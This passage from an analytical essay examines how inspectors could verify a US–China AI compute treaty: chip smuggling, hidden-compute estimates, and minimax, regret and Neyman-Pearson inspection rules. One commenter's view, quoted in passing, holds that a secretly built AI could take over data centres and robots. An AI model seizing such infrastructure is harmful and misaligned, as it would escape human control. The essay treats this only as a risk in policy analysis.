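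Trade statistics provide a partial check. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

These figures are weak evidence that China would break an AI treaty. The controls are American law, and China never agreed to them. Selling the chips is legal inside China. The known smugglers are mostly brokers and companies seeking profit, ranging from large server dealers to a college student with six chips, and they did not have to consider whether an agreement between great powers would collapse. A government that intended to honour a treaty might have tolerated this trade almost as readily as one that did not. If the probability of smuggling on this scale were 90% for a future violator and 75% for a future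 complier, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2, and a 5% prior probability of violation would rise to 5.9%.

The smuggling is much better evidence of what a government could do if it decided to cheat. It shows that front companies and brokers can move large numbers of chips without being discovered right away, and that an inspector who relied on sales records would start with an inventory that was missing many chips.

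### What a state could hide

Koopmanschap and Barten expect owners can account for most of the 4.5 million chips not yet traced to a company, which would leave about a million, or 5% of all chips produced. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is generous, because a cluster would reach it only if one state had all the missing chips.

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, considers deliberate hiding in more detail. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to move their AI chips into data centres that each side can audit, and to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project recommends this "Plan A" but does not predict it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, mostly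 because large data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers have customer records.

The plan's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a reader, estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, with 80% confidence, without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China runs a competent effort starting a year before the agreement, and that the United States carries out the plan's countermeasures competently.

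These percentages measure how much computing power could be hidden, so they are not priors on whether anyone would hide it. A range of 0.1% to 1.4% is compatible with either a 1% or a 90% chance that China would try to hide anything. The plan does not estimate that chance. As Astral Codex Ten explains, it assumes that each side cheats as much as it can and examines whether the agreement would survive.

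Capacity still affects the prior indirectly. As Parshall notes, a rational state evades only if its expected gain exceeds its expected penalty, which in the running example requires a gain above 5.875. A state that can hide more chips may gain more, and one that can hide them better is more likely to escape detection.

How much a state gains from a small hidden stock of chips depends on what it needs them for. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 6,600 of them, or 1% of Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips, could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in less than five days. Technically breaching such an agreement would therefore take very little computing power, but gaining a decisive advantage would take far more. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's calculation that a secret programme with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade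 to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

The chance of escape depends on how much inspection the parties accept. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 sites in the United States could conceal a cluster of sixteen chips. If an evader used 130 of them, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At that detection probability, only a state with a gain above 75 would cheat in the running example. But 3,000 inspections a year is a thousand times as many as Khrushchev was willing to accept in 1963.

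### Would either power try?

In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, readers disagreed about whether the US and Chinese governments would cheat even if they could. One commenter argued that there would be enough political will for such an agreement only if both governments were afraid of AI, in which case neither would want a covert project. The commenter also thought it more than 70% likely that spies would discover such a project, and that bombing would probably follow.

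Another commenter replied that fear does not remove the incentive to cheat. Each government could gain power from an AI somewhat stronger than is best for everyone. If both became more afraid, they would agree on a lower limit, but each would still be tempted to exceed it. The first commenter answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it. The reply was that honour is a separate reason to comply, since fear influences where the limit is set rather than whether a government respects it.

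In the running example, suppose a state would gain 8 from a secret training run that went well and lose 40 if it lost control of the model. It would comply if it put the chance of losing control above 4.4%, because its expected gain would then fall below the cut-off of 5.875. A government that feared AI would probably see at least that much risk in a run far beyond the agreed limit, but it might see much less in a run just above the limit, especially if the negotiators had set the limit low as a precaution. Fear is therefore a better reason to expect that no state will secretly race to superintelligence than to expect that none will cheat at all.

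The benefit of cheating also depends on what the agreement permits. A reply defending the plan argued that a covert project with 100,000 chips would bring little strategic advantage while the declared data centres kept growing, but might bring a lot if the world had dismantled its chip industry. The sceptic of covert projects thought the opposite, because a secretly built AI would be more dangerous in a world full of data centres and robots it could take over. A prior estimated for one agreement may therefore be wrong for another, even between the same two governments.

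It is also unclear whose fear and ambition matter. One critic objected that the scenario treats China as a single actor and overlooks the private interests of its leaders, whose power the agreement might reduce. The reply was that losing the race to the United States could endanger those leaders even more, although they do seem to regard AI as merely an important economic and military technology, much as the American government does. If so, the argument from fear does not yet apply to either government.

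A further comment raised a harder case, in which researchers discover a way to train dangerous systems on very little hardware and both governments know it. Each government would then have to hold back without being able to check that the other was doing the same. The commenter thought such restraint possible but much more demanding than agreeing to a treaty that inspectors can verify.

### A range that crosses a boundary

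This evidence can support a range of priors. An analyst who compares the suspect with all the treaty's members, or who expects both powers to fear AI, could defend a prior of about 1%. An analyst who compares it with thirty states that had motive and means, and allows for undetected violations, could defend 30%. A prior much below 1% would be hard to defend, because an inspector who held it would ignore alarms, which would make cheating safe.

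Priors from 1% to 30% fall on both sides of the 20.9% boundary, above which the inspector in the running example responds whether or not there is an alarm. If the alarm sounds, analysts at both ends of the range would respond, because the probability of a violation rises to 10.8% at the bottom and 84% at the top, both above the action threshold. Without an alarm, the probability falls to 0.4% at the bottom and 15% at the top, so the analyst at the bottom would wait and the one at the top would respond despite having no new evidence against the state.

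Better detection could settle this dispute without agreement on the prior. If the detector caught 76% of violations instead of 60%, with the same false-alarm rate, the absence of an alarm would lower a 30% prior to 9.8%, and both analysts would wait.

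## Worst-case rules when no single prior is credible

Analysts whose priors for a secret training run span 1% to 30% will disagree about what to do when there is no alarm. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the *minimax* rule for deciding without a prior. For each inspection rule available, the inspector calculates the expected loss if the state complies and if it violates, and takes the larger figure. The inspector then chooses the inspection rule for which that figure is smallest. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, quote Wald's view that minimax seems reasonable when a prior does not exist or the experimenter does not know it.

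The inspector also needs little information to use this method. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that a player who guards against the worst needs to know only its own payoffs, while an equilibrium also requires knowing the other side's.

### Responding without evidence

An inspector who never responds loses 11 if the state violates. One who responds only to alarms catches 60% of violations, losing 2 each time, and misses the other 40%, losing 11 each time, for an average loss of 5.6. One who always responds loses 2 if the state violates and 1 if it complies. The worst-case expected losses are 11, 5.6 and 2, so the minimax choice is to respond every time, whatever the detector shows.

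This happens because the inspector loses 2 from a violation even when it responds, but only 1 from responding needlessly. The worst case under every rule is therefore a violation, so the loss from false accusations doesn't affect the comparison. A better detector would not change the choice. If it caught 99% of violations, answering only alarms would still have a worst-case loss of 2.09, slightly more than the 2 from always responding, so the inspector would still ignore the detector.

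A *least favourable prior* is the prior under which the best rule's expected loss is highest. Here it is a 100% probability of cheating, so a minimax inspector acts as if the state were certain to cheat. But a state that expected this would comply, and the inspector would then lose 1 every time, whereas it would lose only 0.05 on average if it responded only to alarms.

### Counting only avoidable losses

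In 1951 Leonard Savage suggested measuring a decision by its *regret*, the extra loss compared with the best decision had the truth been known. If the state violates, the best decision is to respond, which still loses 2. Regret excludes that 2, so the regret from waiting is the further loss of 9 that responding would have prevented. If the state complies, the best decision is to wait, which loses nothing, so the regret from responding is its full loss of 1.

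This subtraction does not change the Bayesian decision or the equilibrium. It lowers the loss from responding to a violation and the loss from missing one by the same amount, so the action threshold is still 10%. But it does change the worst-case calculation, because a violation is no longer automatically the worst case.

Suppose the inspector answers every alarm and also responds to a share s of silences. If the state complies, the inspector responds needlessly to the 5% of cases with an alarm and to a share s of the other 95%. If the state violates, the inspector misses the 40% of cases without an alarm, except for the share s. The expected regrets are

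0.05 + 0.95s if the state complies

0.4 × 9 × (1 − s) = 3.6(1 − s) if the state violates

Raising s increases the regret under compliance and reduces it under violation, so the maximum regret is lowest when the two are equal. Both are 0.79 at s = 3.55/4.55, or 78%.

| Inspector's rule | Expected loss if state complies | Expected loss if state violates | Expected regret if state complies | Expected regret if state violates |
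|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never respond | 0 | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| Answer alarms only | 0.05 | 5.6 | 0.05 | 3.6 |
| Answer alarms and 78% of silences | 0.79 | 2.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Always respond | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Minimax regret is less extreme than plain minimax and makes some use of the detector, but the inspector still responds most of the time when the detector is silent. It would be hard to get a state to accept this rule, because a compliant state would face a response 79% of the time.

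The least favourable prior for regret comes from asking how well the inspector could do if it did know the prior. Let q be the prior. Below 0.92% the best rule is to ignore alarms, and the expected regret is 9q. Between 0.92% and 20.9% it is to answer alarms, with an expected regret of

0.05(1 − q) + 3.6q

which also rises with q. Above 20.9% the best rule is to respond always, and the expected regret is 1 − q, which falls. The peak is at 20.9%, where the expected regret is 0.79, the same figure that the 78% rule guarantees.

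At this prior the inspector is indifferent between responding to silence and waiting, and it has the most to gain from learning the truth.

When evidence comes in degrees, the inspector no longer has to choose at random which silences to respond to, but remains just as suspicious. With the single noisy measurement from the earlier sections, the inspector minimises the largest expected regret by responding to any reading more than 0.28 standard deviations above the level expected under compliance, compared with 2.43 in equilibrium. This means responding to 39% of readings from a compliant state. The least favourable prior probability of a violation is 32%, compared with an equilibrium probability of 0.64%.

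### An opponent with no aims of its own

The least favourable prior is 20.9%, more than twenty times the equilibrium figure of 0.92%, although both come from the same detector and the same inspector's losses. Worst-case reasoning assumes the truth is chosen by an imaginary opponent, which statisticians call nature, whose only aim is to maximise the inspector's regret. The state in the running example instead wants to gain 2 and avoid losing 4.

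A state would behave like nature only if it gained 9 from an undetected violation, nothing from a detected one, and 1 from being falsely accused. It would then want to provoke needless responses, and the inspector would have to guard against that as well as against cheating. Under the 78% rule, the actual state would expect to lose 3.47 by cheating and 0.79 by complying, so it would comply. The inspector would then lose 0.79 on needless responses, about sixteen times what it would lose by responding only to alarms.

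Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, identify the *zero-sum game*, where one side gains exactly what the other loses, as the case in which it does not matter whether the inspector faces nature or a strategic state. An equilibrium of such a game is a pair of minimax strategies. The violator's equilibrium strategy is also the least favourable prior, because the violator maximises its own gain by doing the inspector as much harm as possible. If the state's payoffs were zero-sum with the inspector's, it would cheat 20.9% of the time, and the inspector would respond to every alarm and to 78% of cases with no alarm.

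Avenhaus and Krieger note that announcing a strategy in advance makes no difference in a zero-sum game, because each side can already guarantee itself the equilibrium result even if the other knows its strategy. In the running example, a binding announcement cut the inspector's expected loss from 0.101 to 0.028, so the game cannot be zero-sum. Both sides have an interest in avoiding false alarms, because both lose from them.

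The equilibrium violation probability is also 20.9% when the state's gain from cheating exceeds 5.875, but the inspector then needs to respond to silence less often, only 22% of the time for a state that would gain 8. The 78% share would be the equilibrium for a state that would gain 32.5. Minimax regret therefore approximates equilibrium reasonably well against a state that values a secret training run at about eight times what it would lose by being caught, but poorly against a state that values it less.

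### A set of priors

An inspector usually knows something about the probability of a violation, but may be willing to say only that it lies between two limits. These limits define a set of priors, and the inspector can use a method called *gamma-minimax*, named after the Greek letter that stands for the set. The inspector finds each rule's largest expected loss under any prior in the set, then chooses the rule for which that loss is smallest.

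Gilboa and Schmeidler's version began with an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People offered $100 for guessing the colour of a ball tend to prefer betting on the known urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability can justify this, because if the chance of red in the unknown urn is below 50%, the chance of black must be above 50%. Suppose instead that a person thinks the share of red balls could be anything from 30% to 70%, and judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff. A bet on either colour is then worth $30 with the unknown urn and $50 with the known one.

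Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy several conditions acts as if they had a set of priors and judged each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. One condition is *uncertainty aversion*, meaning that if two gambles are equally attractive, a mixture of them is at least as attractive as either, since mixing can hedge. Another is that mixing each of two options with the same certain outcome, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. The theorem shows that such caution can be consistent, but it derives the set from a person's preferences, so it doesn't help an inspector decide which priors to include.

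Suppose the inspector's priors run from 1% to 10%. Each rule in the table has its largest expected loss at 10%. That loss is 0.605 for responding only to alarms and 1.1 for always or never responding, so the inspector should respond only to alarms. This rule also minimises the largest expected regret, which is 0.05 × 0.9 + 3.6 × 0.1 = 0.405.

If the priors run from 1% to 30%, the two measures lead to different rules. To minimise the largest expected loss, the inspector should always respond, because at a prior of 30% this loses 1.3, while responding only to alarms loses 1.715. To minimise the largest expected regret, the inspector should again follow the 78% rule, which has a largest regret of 0.79, the same as when every prior from 0 to 100% is allowed. Excluding priors above 30% does not reduce this regret, because the range from 1% to 30% already contains the least favourable prior.

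| Range of priors | Rule with the smallest worst expected loss | Rule with the smallest worst expected regret | Worst expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10% | answer alarms | answer alarms | 0.405 |
| 0–20% | answer alarms | answer alarms | 0.76 |
| 15–25% | always respond | answer alarms and 78% of silences | 0.79 |
| 1–30% | always respond | answer alarms and 78% of silences | 0.79 |

The lower limit on the violation probability doesn't affect the choice of rule in these examples. An inspector who puts the probability between 15% and 25% will respond most of the time even when there is no alarm, while one who knows only that it is below 20% can respond to alarms alone, despite having the less precise estimate. Research effort would therefore be better spent on establishing that the probability is below 20.9% than on estimating it precisely.

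An inspector who cannot rule out higher priors might use a less strict measure of regret, which compares the inspector's rule with the best rule for each prior instead of the best decision given the truth. Because no rule can reveal the truth, this measure leaves out errors that even an inspector who knew the prior would make. For the range from 1% to 30%, the inspector would then respond to alarms and to 31% of silences. Both measures are defensible, but their results, 31% and 78%, differ enough that someone would have to justify the choice.

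All these calculations hold the set of priors fixed while the inspector compares rules, so they can repeat the error that O'Neill called myopic thinking. The range is easier to defend if it describes the share of states that would cheat even if the inspector responded to every alarm, but a stricter rule would deter some of those states too. If each of them would gain 8, a binding promise to respond to 22% of silences would stop them, so the 78% rule would require more than three times as many responses to silence as necessary.

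### Second thoughts after the reading

Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle*, questioned minimax even in zero-sum games, where the case for it is strongest. They accepted it as intuitively satisfactory for a game written as a single table of choices and results, but doubted it for games played move by move, in which a player learns something along the way. Ponssard (1974), in *Behavioral Strategies in Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form*, restated their main point, that a player following the minimax plan may reach a stage where another strategy guarantees a better result.

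Ponssard illustrates this with a small poker game, simplified slightly here. One player receives a high or a low card with equal probability and either raises or drops out, which ends the game with no payment. After a raise, the second player can give up and pay 1, or call, which means paying 3 against a high card and winning 2 against a low one. The second player's minimax plan is to call a third of the time, which limits the expected loss to 5/6 per game. A second player who always gave up would lose 1 per game to an opponent who always raised.

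Once the opponent has raised, however, giving up guarantees a loss of exactly 1, while calling a third of the time has an expected loss of 5/3 if the opponent raises only with high cards. A player who wants the best guarantee would therefore adopt the minimax plan before the game but abandon it after seeing the raise.

An inspector using minimax regret has this problem because its calculation amounts to a zero-sum game against nature in which the detector's reading arrives partway through. Before the reading, its best plan is to respond to every alarm and to 78% of silences. Suppose it redoes the calculation after the reading. Responding has a regret of 1 if the state complied, and waiting has a regret of 9 if the state violated. The inspector now minimizes its largest expected regret by responding with probability 90%, which gives an expected regret of 0.9 whether the state complied or violated.

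This calculation does not use the detector's reading, because if the prior could be anything from 0 to 100%, so could the posterior, however strong the evidence. An inspector who reconsiders after seeing the reading would therefore ignore it and respond 90% of the time, with or without an alarm. This plan has a largest expected regret of 0.9, which is worse than the 0.79 of the inspector's original plan.

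A Bayesian with a prior of 20.9% has no such second thoughts, because an alarm raises the probability of cheating to 76% and silence lowers it to exactly the action threshold. An inspector whose priors range from 1% to 10% has none either. An alarm moves that range to 10.8–57%, entirely above the threshold, and silence moves it to 0.4–4.5%, entirely below. With priors from 1% to 30% the problem returns, because the range after silence extends to both sides of the threshold, and the inspector would respond 90% of the time instead of 78%.

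The same can happen after an alarm. If the priors run from 0 to 20%, the inspector plans to answer every alarm. After an alarm, though, the probabilities of cheating run from 0 to 75%, on both sides of the threshold, and the inspector would answer only 90% of alarms. Aumann and Maschler's objection therefore applies whenever the range of priors crosses 0.92% or 20.9%, the two priors at which the best rule changes. An inspector in that position has to fix its procedure before the data arrive and keep to it.

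Hargreaves Heap and Seven report that Aumann and Maschler did lean towards worst-case play in another kind of game, the *unprofitable* game, in which each side can guarantee itself as much by playing safe as it expects to get in equilibrium. There seems little reason to take the risks of an equilibrium strategy for no extra reward. Experiments give limited support to either prediction. Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, tested two such games and found that neither safe play nor equilibrium play accounted for more than 53% of choices.

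The running example is not unprofitable, because both sides expect to do better in equilibrium than they can guarantee. The inspector can guarantee losing no more than 2 and expects to lose 0.101 in equilibrium. The state can guarantee losing no more than 1 and expects to lose 0.028.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven argue for comparing what players actually receive when they meet, rather than what they are guaranteed. They construct games in which two players who both play safe do better than two who play an equilibrium. In the running example, however, two cautious players do much worse, because the inspector always responds and the state always complies, so each loses 1.

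### Assuming a violation

Nuclear inspectors design their measurements as if material had been diverted, an assumption called the *diversion hypothesis*. This avoids the need for a prior on cheating without requiring inspectors to respond to everything. Avenhaus and Krieger quote a 1983 defence of the hypothesis by Grümm, who compared it to airport security. Screeners have to assume that any bag might contain something forbidden, and they can do so without suspecting any particular passenger. The hypothesis also applies equally to every state, so it avoids the dispute about subjective judgments that divided the IAEA's members.

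The method belongs to a statistical tradition named after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. The inspector first fixes the false-alarm rate it will tolerate and considers only tests with that rate. A violator can hide in many ways, so the inspector judges each test by its probability of detecting the violation it is most likely to miss, and chooses the test for which that probability is highest.

Avenhaus and Zamir divide the larger inspection game into two parts. The first takes the violation and the false-alarm rate as given. The inspector wants to maximise the detection probability and the violator wants to minimise it, so their interests are exactly opposed and their minimax strategies are also equilibrium strategies. The second part, which is not zero-sum, determines how often the state violates and what false-alarm rate the inspector should set.

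A hidden training run could be analysed in the same way. Suppose a state needs 10 units of power and can split the load between two grids. The inspector measures unexplained consumption on each, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 2 units on the first grid and 4 on the second. Under Avenhaus and Zamir's formula, the state is hardest to detect if it divides the load in proportion to the squares of these standard deviations, with 2 units on the first grid and 8 on the second. The inspector's best test adds the two readings and, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, detects the run 72% of the time.

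Neither side can improve on this. The total is the same however the state divides the load, so changing the split would not lower the detection probability. If the state uses the 2–8 split, no other test with the same false-alarm rate would catch it more often. Dividing the load evenly would be a needless risk for the state, because an inspector who guessed this could design a test that detected it 87% of the time. The 2–8 split is thus both a least favourable prior about how the state hides and what a competent violator would do.

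The inspector still has to choose a false-alarm rate. Avenhaus and Krieger say that practitioners use a conventional value such as 1% or 5%. The two also work out how an inspector could choose the best rate, but note that nobody has yet applied the procedure, because it depends heavily on knowing both sides' payoffs.

The choice of false-alarm rate affects which states are deterred. With the single noisy measurement and the running example's payoffs, a 1% rate gives a detection probability of 37%. If the inspector answers every alarm, this deters states that would gain up to 2.4 from an undetected violation. A 5% rate gives a detection probability of 64% and deters states that would gain up to 6.9. An inspectorate that picks 1% out of statistical habit is in effect assuming that no state it inspects would gain more than 2.4.

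### How many visits

The same approach can determine when to inspect. In one of Avenhaus and Krieger's models, a thorough check at the end of the year always finds any violation, and the inspector can make one surprise visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter. A violator wants to remain undetected for as long as possible. If the inspector chooses the three dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, a violation goes undetected for at most 5.5 months on average, whenever it starts, so the inspector does not need to estimate when it would begin. The schedule also remains an equilibrium strategy if there is no violation, so the inspector does not need to know whether the state is complying.

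In Rothenstein and Zamir's version, the visit can come at any moment. If it never fails to detect a violation, the violation goes undetected for an average of 1/e of the year, or 4.4 months. With the running example's detection probability of 60% and false-alarm rate of 5%, their formula gives 6.6 months. False alarms help the violator because a false alarm before the violation begins reveals that the year's only surprise visit is over.

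These models take the number of visits as given, and Avenhaus and Krieger leave the expense of inspection out of the inspector's payoff. Extending their quarterly example to other numbers of visits shows the effect of leaving it out. Suppose the inspector loses 1 for each month a violation goes undetected and 0.05 for each visit.

| Surprise visits in the year | Longest average time undetected (months) | Violation probability above which the last visit is worth its cost |
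|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | – |
| 1 | 5.5 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 5% |

A second visit saves 1.5 months if the state violates and nothing if it complies, so it justifies its cost of 0.05 only if the probability of violation is at least 0.05/1.5, or 3.3%. The inspector can schedule any given number of visits without a prior, but needs one to decide how many to buy. An analyst who put the probability at 1% would buy one visit, and one who put it at 30% would buy all three.

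Avenhaus and Krieger would base the number of visits on what is needed to deter cheating. They call an inspection system effective if the inspected party's equilibrium strategy is to comply, and efficient if it achieves this at the lowest cost. If being caught would cancel 4.5 months of a violator's gains, two visits would deter it and one would not, so the efficient number is two. With this method, the inspector has to estimate what the state would gain and lose by cheating instead of how likely it is to cheat, but may know those gains and losses no better than that probability.
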